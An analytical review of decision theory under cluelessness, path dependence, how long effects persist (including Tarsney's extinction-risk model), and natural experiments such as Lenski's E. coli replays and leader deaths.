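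A large enough foreseeable benefit can make the whole range positive. If the act also does 0.5 units of good for certain, the range becomes −0.3 to +1.7, which still includes zero, so the benefit would need to be more than 0.8 units. If the two futures differed in value by a billion units instead of 40, it would need to be more than 20 million.

This makes cluelessness different from a tie. If two options were exactly equal, adding any benefit to one of them would make it better. Here, a benefit of 0.5 isn't enough to make acting better than not acting.

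Two acts with overlapping ranges can still be comparable. Suppose a second act has the same effects as the first, plus a guaranteed benefit of 0.1. Its range is −0.7 to +1.3, almost the same as the first act's range of −0.8 to +1.2, but it is better by 0.1 on every probability function in the set. An analyst therefore has to compare acts under each function, not just compare the ends of their ranges.

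Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the sign is unknown. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every function, so it permits both acting and not acting in the example. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any function, so it permits neither. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. She thinks the third comes closest to explaining why these choices feel so uncomfortable, because a person has to choose even though it is indeterminate which options are permissible.

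### Insisting on a single estimate

The traditional response is to choose a best estimate anyway. Greaves calls this the orthodox Bayesian position and allows that it may be correct. Someone who settles on a change of +0.005 gets an expected difference of +0.2, but another person with the same evidence might settle on −0.005 and get −0.2.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) rejects this position and replies to its defenders. Some of them argue that no two options can be incomparable, since we have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't show that we have any reason to choose one option over the other. Others say that the discomfort of naming a number is only psychological. He replies that he objects to the number because it is arbitrary, not because it is hard to name.

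A better argument for using best estimates is that our intuitions might be slightly more accurate than chance. If they were right about which act was better 51 per cent of the time, it would seem reasonable to follow them when we had nothing else to go on. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that they are this accurate about the far future. Some research on near-term forecasting is encouraging, but we would have to weigh it against possible biases, such as a tendency to think of the possibilities that interest us, and he thinks it is unclear how to do that.

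Even someone who accepts best estimates should also report the range. If the range is −0.8 to +1.2 and the report gives only +0.2, readers can't tell that another careful analyst could have given a negative number.

The range might be narrow enough in some important cases for this not to matter. Kollin and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable probability function would put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Reducing the number of nuclear weapons might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. They accept that we may know the value of an event with lasting effects, such as human extinction, the kind of event Tarsney's model concerns. But we could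 know that and still not know which acts make extinction less likely.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A list of possible effects may also leave out the most important ones. Someone in 1800 listing the main dangers of the next two centuries would not have thought of nuclear war. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that ordinary expected values can't deal with this problem, which he calls unawareness. He replaces them with an imprecise version meant to account for what we haven't thought of.

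In his 2026 summary, DiGiovanni argues from three premises. First, to justify preferring one act on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts. It follows that impartial concern for the whole future never gives us a reason to prefer one act to another. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since we could still have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion.

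DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the effects we haven't thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out, because each new consideration we discover is evidence about the others. This argument wouldn't work for someone who had discovered nothing yet, because that person could expect future discoveries to point either way. But we have already discovered some considerations, and the ones we have missed might be more likely to resemble them.

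Another critic objects that unawareness affects everyday decisions too, and we aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our judgment where we understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. Attempts to improve the far future don't meet these conditions, and newly discovered considerations have repeatedly reversed people's conclusions about them. This seems right about everyday decisions and the far future, but many cases fall in between, such as a constitution meant to last for two centuries.

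If many acts are incomparable, a series of reasonable choices can also have a bad result. Suppose someone has option A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. If B is incomparable with both A and A−, neither swap seems to be a mistake, but the person ends up with A− when they could have kept A. Kollin and colleagues would avoid this by evaluating whole plans. Making both swaps is worse than keeping A, so a sensible person would rule out that plan at the start.

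The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event in August 2026, collected further responses to DiGiovanni. One of them involves mixed actions, which choose between other actions at random. Suppose the set contains only two probability functions. Act X has an expected value of 10 on the first and −10 on the second, act Y has −10 and 10, and act Z has −1 on both. Z is incomparable with X and with Y. But tossing a coin to decide between X and Y has an expected value of 0 on both functions, so it is better than Z. This would refute the claim that no act is ever preferable to another, as long as we can find real acts that resemble Z, but it wouldn't help us choose between X and Y.

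### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose basing our choices only on the effects we aren't clueless about, an approach they call bracketing. They illustrate it with a donor choosing between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to sick children.

| | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who would like a wish | 0 | 1 |
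| Future generations, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future generations, if resources last | 50 | 50 |

If the donation goes to the wish charity, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, and the expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If it goes to the malaria charity, the chance is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 because the population might grow. The malaria donation is then worth between −60 and 15, which could be more or less than 6, so the two donations are incomparable. Bracketing leaves out future generations, so the malaria donation is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1.

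This example has a mistake that is easy to fix. With these probabilities, the malaria charity can never be better for future generations than the wish charity, and it might be worse, so by the paper's own definition the donor isn't clueless about future generations and shouldn't leave them out. If the lowest probability is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the malaria charity might be better or worse for them, and bracketing works as intended.

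There are two versions of bracketing. The bottom-up version considers each person separately, leaves out everyone we are clueless about, and adds up the effects on the rest. This can go badly wrong. Suppose we have no idea how likely some event is, and two options affect three people as follows:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
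| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

We are clueless about which option is better for the second person and about which is better for the third. Under the bottom-up version, we leave both of them out and choose A for the sake of the first person, although B has a higher total whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which we look for the largest groups for which we can compare the options. Here, that group is all three people, so we choose B.

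The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* by Impartial Partially (2026) defends the first version, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. But it is hard to consider people individually when an act changes who will exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, but the result can depend on how we divide them. In the corrected charity example, suppose we treat the child at risk of malaria and all future generations as one unit. We are clueless about that unit, so we leave it out, and only the child who would like a wish remains. Both versions then choose the wish charity. Kollin and colleagues ask for fine divisions, which would prevent this, but we still have to decide how fine.

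Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people affected, and the effect on Ben depends on an event of unknown probability.

| Option | Ann | Ben, if the event happens | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We choose A over B because A is better for Ann and we are clueless about which is better for Ben. We choose B over C for the same reasons. But we choose C over A because C is better for Ben whether or not the event happens, and he gains more than Ann loses.

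Kollin and colleagues show that this circular ranking need not lead people through a series of trades to a worse version of what they started with, provided they rule out bad plans before bracketing. They acknowledge that their method may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when it should. The circle is a more basic problem for a measure, because no set of scores can match it. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Bracketing might help a donor choose a charity, usually by favouring effects in the near future, but it can't measure how much difference each charity makes to the long-run future.

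## Path dependence and how long a difference lasts

A butterfly's flap can change which storms happen in a distant year without changing how likely storms are. Other early events change the probabilities too, sometimes permanently. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left at first, the rest have a reason to copy them, and soon everybody keeps left. A dog running into the road early on could determine which side everybody ends up driving on.

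A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on the order or content of early events. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term has come to mean little more than that history matters. He distinguishes processes in which the past affects only particular outcomes from those in which it also affects their long-run distribution. An event has to change the long-run distribution to make a permanent difference. The discovery of gold near Sutter's Mill affected which parts of the American West filled up first, but people might eventually have moved to California anyway.

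Page also distinguishes the order of events from their content. Suppose jurors announce their opinions one at a time, and each is influenced only by how many earlier jurors said "guilty". Page calls this "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") because the order of the earlier opinions doesn't matter. He reserves "path dependence" for cases where the order matters. An early event can have a permanent effect in either case, so the broader meaning, which covers both, is more useful for measuring long-run differences.

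### Adding a ball to an urn

The standard example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles towards a fixed value, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Every final share is equally likely. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both are blue is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

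Now suppose an agent adds a red ball before the first draw. The expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability density at a share of x changes from 1 to 2x, so high shares become more likely than low ones. The chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4. No other event's probability changes by more, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/4.

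The effect doesn't fade. With two red balls and one blue, the expected share of red after the next draw is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3, and it stays at 2/3 however many draws follow. But adding the same ball to a fuller urn has much less effect.

| Urn before the agent acts | Expected final share of red | Expected share with one more red ball | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
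| 50 red, 50 blue | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.04 |
| 99 red, 1 blue | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.004 |

The size of an agent's effect therefore depends on when the agent acts and on what others have already done. Adding a ball to the first urn takes no more skill or effort than adding one to the second, but it changes the expected share about 34 times as much. Similarly, a founder's high score may be due more to timing than to ability.

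The choice of measure matters here too. The change in the expected share is 34 times smaller in the second urn than in the first, but total variation is only 6 times smaller. The final share in the second urn is almost certain to be close to 0.5, so even a small push has some effect on which colour ends up in the majority.

Page calls a Pólya urn phat-dependent because only the number of balls of each colour matters, not the order of the draws. He describes another urn in which order does matter, because the number of balls that match each past draw keeps doubling. The first draw then directly determines the colour of about half the balls in the long run, the second a quarter, and the tenth about one in a thousand.

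### When early events stop mattering

A small change to the rule makes the past irrelevant in the long run. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, the person drawing adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, an extra red ball again raises the expected share of red by 0.167 at first. But red draws now add blue balls, so the increase shrinks to about 0.006 after 10 draws and 0.0001 after 100. Page suggests that politics may sometimes work this way, because each side tries harder when the other succeeds.

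The Ergodic Theorem shows that many processes have only one long-run distribution. Page states it for a process with a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. The long-run share of time in each state is then the same wherever the process starts. Suppose two parties compete for power and the one in office has a 2/3 chance of keeping it at each election. Compared with losing the first election, winning it raises a party's chance of being in office by 1 in the first term, 1/3 in the second, 1/9 in the third, and so on. These differences add up to 1.5 extra terms, but the party's long-run share of time in office doesn't change.

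Anyone who claims that an event changed the very long run must therefore explain which of these conditions fails. The event may have changed the rules, or it may have led to a state with no way back.

However, as with mixing, the influence of the past may fade very slowly. If the parties had a 1 in 10,000 chance of swapping places each year, 82 per cent of the initial difference would remain after 1,000 years, but almost none after 100,000.

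### Competing technologies

In Arthur's main model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Two types of people, in equal numbers, arrive in random order and each choose one technology. R-agents naturally prefer A and S-agents prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People choose whichever is worth more to them when they arrive, and keep it.

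Suppose A is worth 10 plus the number of earlier A-adopters to an R-agent, and 5.5 plus that number to an S-agent. For B, these values are reversed. At first, everybody follows their natural preference, so A's lead over B rises by one when an R-agent arrives and falls by one when an S-agent does. Once A is five ahead, its extra users outweigh an S-agent's preference of 4.5 for B. Everybody then chooses A, and its market share tends to 100 per cent. B wins in the same way if it gets five ahead first. One of them is bound to get five ahead eventually, on average after 25 adopters.

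Arthur compares this with technologies that become less useful as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When one technology gets far ahead, people choose the other, so chance events average out and an observer can predict the market shares.

Arthur finds that when technologies improve with use, the result is harder to predict and can be inefficient. Suppose everybody has the same tastes, technology A is worth 10 plus a tenth of the number of earlier A-adopters, and technology B is worth 8 plus the number of earlier B-adopters. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 108 if people had chosen it instead.

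The result also becomes hard to change. In the example with two types of people, once A is 100 ahead, a subsidy for B would have to be worth more than 95.5 to win back even the S-agents. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that this lock-in can get worse if people choose partly by predicting what later adopters will do.

The model also gives a measure of each adopter's influence. Before lock-in, replacing an R-agent with an S-agent lowers A's chance of winning by 0.2, whether the R-agent arrives first or when A is already four ahead. After lock-in, the replacement makes no difference. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, the influence of each extra ball declines gradually.

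In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, the order in which people arrive can affect which technology wins. Technology A wins if five R-agents arrive before five S-agents, but B wins if the S-agents arrive first.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to introduce path-dependent sequences, in which events from long ago, even accidental ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. According to the usual story, QWERTY typewriters dominated the early market, so people learned to type on them, which gave buyers a reason to choose more of them.

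Critics dispute the further claim that the market chose badly. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) calls it a truism that the past influences the future, but objects to the more dramatic theory that people get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, find virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its rival, Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies they cite put typing speeds 2.3 to 6.2 per cent higher on Dvorak than on QWERTY.

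This evidence concerns whether QWERTY is inefficient, not whether early accidents led to it. If an accident did decide the layout, it could have made a very large counterfactual difference to the arrangement of keys and almost none to value. Even a small speed advantage from another layout could add up across everyone who types, though people would have to spend time retraining.

Page disagrees with the usual explanation for a different reason. He thinks QWERTY's growing popularity mattered mainly because it drove out other layouts. If each sale made one layout more attractive without making the other less so, and people were happy to own several typewriters, everybody might end up with both, whichever sold first. Lock-in happens because people seldom want a second keyboard and gain little from learning a rare one. An analyst looking for path dependence should therefore ask what an early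 choice prevented, as well as what it encouraged.

A growing advantage does not always lead to path dependence. Petrol, steam and electric cars all became more practical as more people used them, and electric cars initially outsold petrol ones. But it was easier to get petrol than electricity to America's mostly rural population. Page thinks that if history ran a million times, petrol would win almost every time. If he is right, an inventor who gave electric cars an early lead would have made a difference for a few years without changing which type of car eventually won. Nobody can rerun history to test this, but experimenters have rerun smaller social processes.

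### How long an effect lasts

Most effects last more than a day but not forever. Suppose there is a constant chance, r, that something will undo an effect each year. The effect then lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, or about e⁻ʳᵗ when r is small. If r is 1 per cent, the average is 100 years. About 37 per cent of such effects last longer than that, but only about 1 in 23,000 last 1,000 years.

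*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Tarsney, considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will last. The difference an attempt makes ends if the world later leaves that state, or if the world would have reached the same state by then anyway. Suppose a reform has a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, and without the campaign for it, someone else would have had a 4 per cent chance of passing it each year. The reform might last for a century, but the campaign's effect lasts only about 20 years, because the two chances add up to an r of 5 per cent.

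Uncertainty about r makes the expected duration longer than the average value of r suggests. If r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the effect will last either 100 or 10,000 years on average, so its expected duration is 5,050 years. Using the average of the two rates gives only 198 years. Tarsney points out that an effect's survival is evidence about r. If the effect is still there after 1,000 years, r is almost certainly 0.01 per cent.

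### Do most effects wash out?

Many people think the effects of nearly everything we do will wash out, leaving the far future much as it would have been. If so, the expected difference most acts make comes almost entirely from their effects in the near future. Tarsney reviews several reasons to take this view seriously. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and it is hard to find anyone who successfully predicted events centuries in advance. But nobody has a large set of forecasts covering more than a century, so there is little direct evidence either way.

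Tarsney separates the claim that we lack the power to change the far future from the claim that we don't know how to, and finds the second more plausible. Someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. Most of us could physically write the same words, but we don't know what they are.

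Unpredictability alone doesn't make an expected difference fade. Tarsney imagines a society whose values improve or deteriorate at random. Suppose that in each period they rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, with equal probability. A reformer who raises them by one step today raises their expected level by one step at every later date. But the total variation distance between the distributions with and without the reform shrinks to about 0.05 after 100 periods and 0.005 after 10,000, because the range of possible levels keeps growing. An analyst who used only total variation would therefore conclude that the reform's effect had faded, even though its effect on the expected level hadn't changed.

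### Tarsney's model

Extinction is the most obvious effect that might not wash out, since an extinct species doesn't come back. Tarsney uses it to test whether a chance of changing the far future can be worth more than a reliable benefit now. He imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to spend on either public health in poor countries or reducing the risk of human extinction. The public health programme would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, and Tarsney treats this as one unit of value. His formula for the other option is

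value = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × number of stars settled by time t) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

The integral starts 1,000 years from now, at t = 0. It ends when the last stars burn out, about 100 trillion years later.

| Parameter | Meaning | Tarsney's main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | Value per year of civilisation on Earth | 600,000 units |
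| vₛ | Value per year for each settled star | 30,000 units |
| Speed | How fast humanity spreads through space | A tenth of the speed of light |
| r | Yearly rate of events that wipe out the difference | Left open |

Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low p. He supposes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for 1,000 years, they would raise its chance by at least 1 percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. At $1 million for 20,000 hours, that sum buys two trillionths of the total, and multiplying this fraction by 1 per cent gives a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

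The rate r includes later catastrophes that would destroy humanity even if it survived the first 1,000 years. It also includes events that would let another civilisation take humanity's place if humanity had died out, such as another intelligent species evolving on Earth or a civilisation arriving from elsewhere. Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 a year, but has no firm lower limit for it.

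He also considers a simpler version in which humanity never leaves the solar system and lasts at most another 500 million years. The number of stars then drops out of the formula, leaving roughly p × vₑ/r. A result above 1 in the table means reducing extinction risk is better than public health.

| r per year | Value if humanity stays near Earth | Value if it spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
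| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.19 | 449 billion |

If humanity spreads through space, work to prevent extinction is better when r is below about 1.35 in 10,000, which Tarsney considers plausible. If humanity stays near Earth, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million, which Tarsney considers very demanding.

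The third column rises quickly because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If a difference lasts ten times as long, humanity can reach 1,000 times as many stars and benefit from them for ten times as long, so the value rises by a factor of 10,000, as it does between the second and third rows. Later the growth slows for a while because stars are much sparser outside the Milky Way.

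These thresholds also depend heavily on p. Tarsney mentions another estimate of the effect of spending on extinction risk, which implies that p is at least 10⁻⁷. Work to reduce extinction risk would then be better than public health work even if humanity stayed near Earth, as long as r was below 0.06. A reader who found this estimate more realistic could accept Tarsney's conclusion without assuming that humanity will spread into space.

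### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Tarsney argues that we shouldn't rely on a single estimate of each parameter, because a small chance of a very favourable value can outweigh everything else. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will spread through space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The chance of both is also one in a million, which is enough to make work on preventing extinction worth 47 times as much as work on public health.

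In a more extreme scenario, future people surround stars with computers that run simulated minds, and each star produces about three million billion times as much value as in the main estimate. Tarsney gives this scenario a probability of at least one in a million if humanity spreads through space. Combining it with the low value of r raises the result from 47 units to about 158 billion, but the combination has a probability of only one in a trillion.

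Even then, the philanthropist's money has only a tiny chance of making the difference. In the first case, the chance is one in a million times p, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney worries that it is fanatical to give up a reliable benefit for such a small chance. He suggests testing this by ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability, and seeing how large that probability must be before public health becomes the better choice. It could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less with pessimistic estimates, but more than 10⁻⁸ with optimistic ones.

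Tarsney concludes that the case for influencing the far future survives if we simply maximise expected value, but may depend on these tiny probabilities. This is a serious problem for measurement, because little evidence could settle what the probabilities are. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but at that probability the extra 158 billion units would disappear.

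### Locking in institutions and values

Institutions and values might also last a very long time. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that some political courses are almost impossible to reverse once a country has started on them. Page gives the example of American health insurance, drawing on work by Jacob Hacker. Wage controls during the Second World War prevented firms from raising pay but allowed them to offer benefits, so many began to provide health insurance. Workers came to expect it, a health-care system grew up to serve employers instead of individuals, and these arrangements lasted long after the wage controls ended.

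People's habits can also carry the influence of one institution over to the next. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) models how behaviour learned under earlier institutions affects how well a new one works. Two countries could then adopt the same constitution and get different results because their earlier institutions differed.

All this shows only that institutions can be hard to change, not that they will last for millions of years. Page warns that other branches of government may reverse a temporary shift in the balance of power. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms than for extinction, because later generations can repeal a reform, or introduce it themselves if we fail to. He allows that some institutions and values may become locked in after a period when people can still change them, but we may not know which ones or when that period ends.

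Another objection to the reply from extinction is that humanity might survive for a very long time while its societies drift between good and bad. If the good and bad periods balanced out, preventing extinction would have almost no expected value, even though its effect lasted. Tarsney doubts that they would balance so exactly, but thinks the objection deserves investigation. If the objection is right, locking in good institutions could matter more than survival alone.

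An effect can also last a long time without being important. Tarsney points out that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

### Choosing the time horizon

The ranking of two acts can depend on the date at which an analyst stops counting, because effects last for different lengths of time. Suppose one reform adds 50 units of value a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its effect, while another adds 1 unit a year and has a 0.1 per cent chance. The first reform has the higher expected total over a century, but the second has the higher expected total if the analyst counts indefinitely.

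| Years counted | Expected total from the first reform | Expected total from the second reform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 326 | 10 |
| 100 | 500 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 632 |
| No limit | 500 | 1,000 |

The second reform has the higher total only if the analyst counts at least 693 years, but its contribution at a given date is larger after only 38 years. A claim that one reform matters more is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a date and whether the measure covers only that date or everything up to it.

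Estimates for later years are less reliable, so a longer horizon isn't always better. If the second reform's yearly chance of losing its effect were really 0.3 per cent, its total over an unlimited horizon would be 333 instead of 1,000, and it would never overtake the first, though its ten-year total would hardly change. A short horizon leaves out most of what the second reform might achieve, but a long one makes the ranking depend on a rate that nobody will be able to measure for centuries.

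### Opening a path and keeping it open

It is also hard to divide credit between the event that started something and the later events that kept it going. Suppose a founder writes a constitution that is worth 10 units a century and lasts for ten centuries. At the end of each of the first nine centuries, a crisis would have destroyed it permanently if a defender hadn't stepped in.

Without the founder, all 100 units would be lost, so the founder's realised difference is 100. Losing the first defender would lose 90 units, and losing the last would lose 10. These ten differences add up to 550, although the constitution was worth 100. Shapley values would instead divide the 100 units, giving the founder about 29 and the last defender 1.

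The founder's expected difference also depends on how likely the later defences were to succeed. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the constitution had an expected value of only about 20 units when the founder wrote it. The other 80 came from the later defences all succeeding, which the founder couldn't have counted on.

In Arthur's model, even the opening event is hard to identify, because each of the about 25 adopters who typically arrive before lock-in changes the winner's chances by the same amount. There is no reason to single out the first adopter or the one who puts a technology five ahead. Arthur adds that it would be a mistake to explain the result afterwards by saying that the better technology won.

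## Experiments and natural experiments on single agents and events

Arthur could calculate how much each adopter mattered because he wrote the rules of his model market. Nobody knows the rules that govern history, and only one of the two futures in a counterfactual difference happens. Researchers can still observe something like the world without the agent or event if they run a small process many times, if chance removes a person, or if an old event affected some places more than others.

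### Eight copies of a music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small social process eight times in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. The researchers assigned everybody at random, and every song started with no downloads.

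The researchers measured how unpredictable a song's success was by comparing its market share in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. A song with 2, 5 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 3, 6 and 3 percentage points, or 4 on average. Some difference would appear even if nobody copied anybody, because no two groups have exactly the same tastes. The researchers therefore split the people who saw no download counts into two random groups, 1,000 times, and found that the differences between these groups were smaller than the differences between worlds.

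In a second experiment, the worlds listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous. Success became more unequal and less predictable. The songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among people choosing independently, first in one world and 40th in another.

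Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from participants with different backgrounds and preferences. Their earlier paper, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), tested how long false popularity lasts by inverting the popularity ranking of songs for some of 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

None of this measures the influence of a single participant, because each world had entirely different participants. Measuring that influence would require many pairs of worlds that were alike except for one person. The researchers ran each world until the market shares were fairly steady, but they don't know whether its hits would still have been hits a year later. They also expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people talk to each other and firms advertise.

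### Twelve populations of bacteria

Bacteria make much longer replays possible. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life, doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, and regretted that nobody could run the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews smaller versions that biologists have since carried out. In the best known of these, Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone in 1988. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations, so they can later restart a population from any of these samples. The populations have passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

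Evolution appears more repeatable for some features than for others. All twelve populations now grow much faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Many of the same genes have mutated in several populations, but the exact mutations are rarely the same. Half the populations have evolved much higher mutation rates. Most populations are about equally fit in the liquid they evolved in, but their fitness varies considerably on a different food source.

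The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers grew several-fold. This might have required only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population. Or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve, in which case replays from later samples should produce it more often.

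Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by restarting the population from 16 points in its history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. By then, something had apparently made citrate use more likely to evolve, long before there was a visible difference in what the bacteria ate.

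*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helps explain the delay. It found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original bacteria, but cells that had it would have lost out to others rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful for a while. It became slightly beneficial again after further mutations, when competition over glucose had slowed and cells with a weak advantage could survive.

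Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment is a case of contingency. When citrate was the only food, their bacteria evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations. When they copied Lenski's method but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate use evolved in a week or two. Their bacteria were from a different strain, K12. They point out that Lenski's strain has a broken gene that makes citrate harder to exploit, and they expect that all twelve of his populations would have evolved citrate use quickly if he had started with K12.

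Minnich and Hovde may be right about K12, but it is a different baseline from the one Lenski used. Lenski's replays compare earlier and later members of the same population under the same conditions, and the later ones were more likely to succeed. Minnich and Hovde's experiments show that the advantage of a particular history can disappear if the environment or the starting strain changes. Both results can be true, so anyone who calls an event contingent has to say what else they are holding fixed.

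Blount and colleagues' review covers 51 replay studies involving 17 species. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness varied greatly at first but became much more similar within 1,000 generations, so most of the effect of their separate histories on fitness disappeared. In another, a lineage that was less fit than its rival eventually won because it was more likely to produce very beneficial mutations, so predicting the winner from short-run fitness would have given the wrong answer.

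A more recent study, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024), reports both extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency, so newer work hasn't settled the matter. Generalising from any of these experiments to human societies would be risky, because natural selection pushes separate populations towards similar solutions, and Blount and colleagues say it has no clear equivalent in human history.

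### Leaders who died in office

Chance sometimes removes a country's leader, creating a natural experiment that researchers could not run themselves. For *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They selected the 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries had enough data on economic growth. They excluded assassinations because the state of the country might have caused them.

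For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth changes for many reasons, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. The variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher than normal. They calculated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the previous leader's. If successive leaders tend to be alike, the true effect is larger.

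On average, growth changed by almost exactly zero after a death, because some countries did better and others did worse. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with the deaths dated five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. They also found that growth didn't predict when leaders would die. Both checks support the assumption that chance determined the timing.

The effect came from autocrats. Among them, a one standard deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders, but with only about 22 deaths of democratic leaders in the sample, they could easily have missed an effect.

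The "without" world here contains a successor, so the study measures the difference between two leaders from the day one of them dies. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Even if the change of leader caused the whole gap, we could infer little from it about how China would have developed if Mao had never lived. Mao had ruled for 27 years when he died in 1976, and his death didn't undo his revolution.

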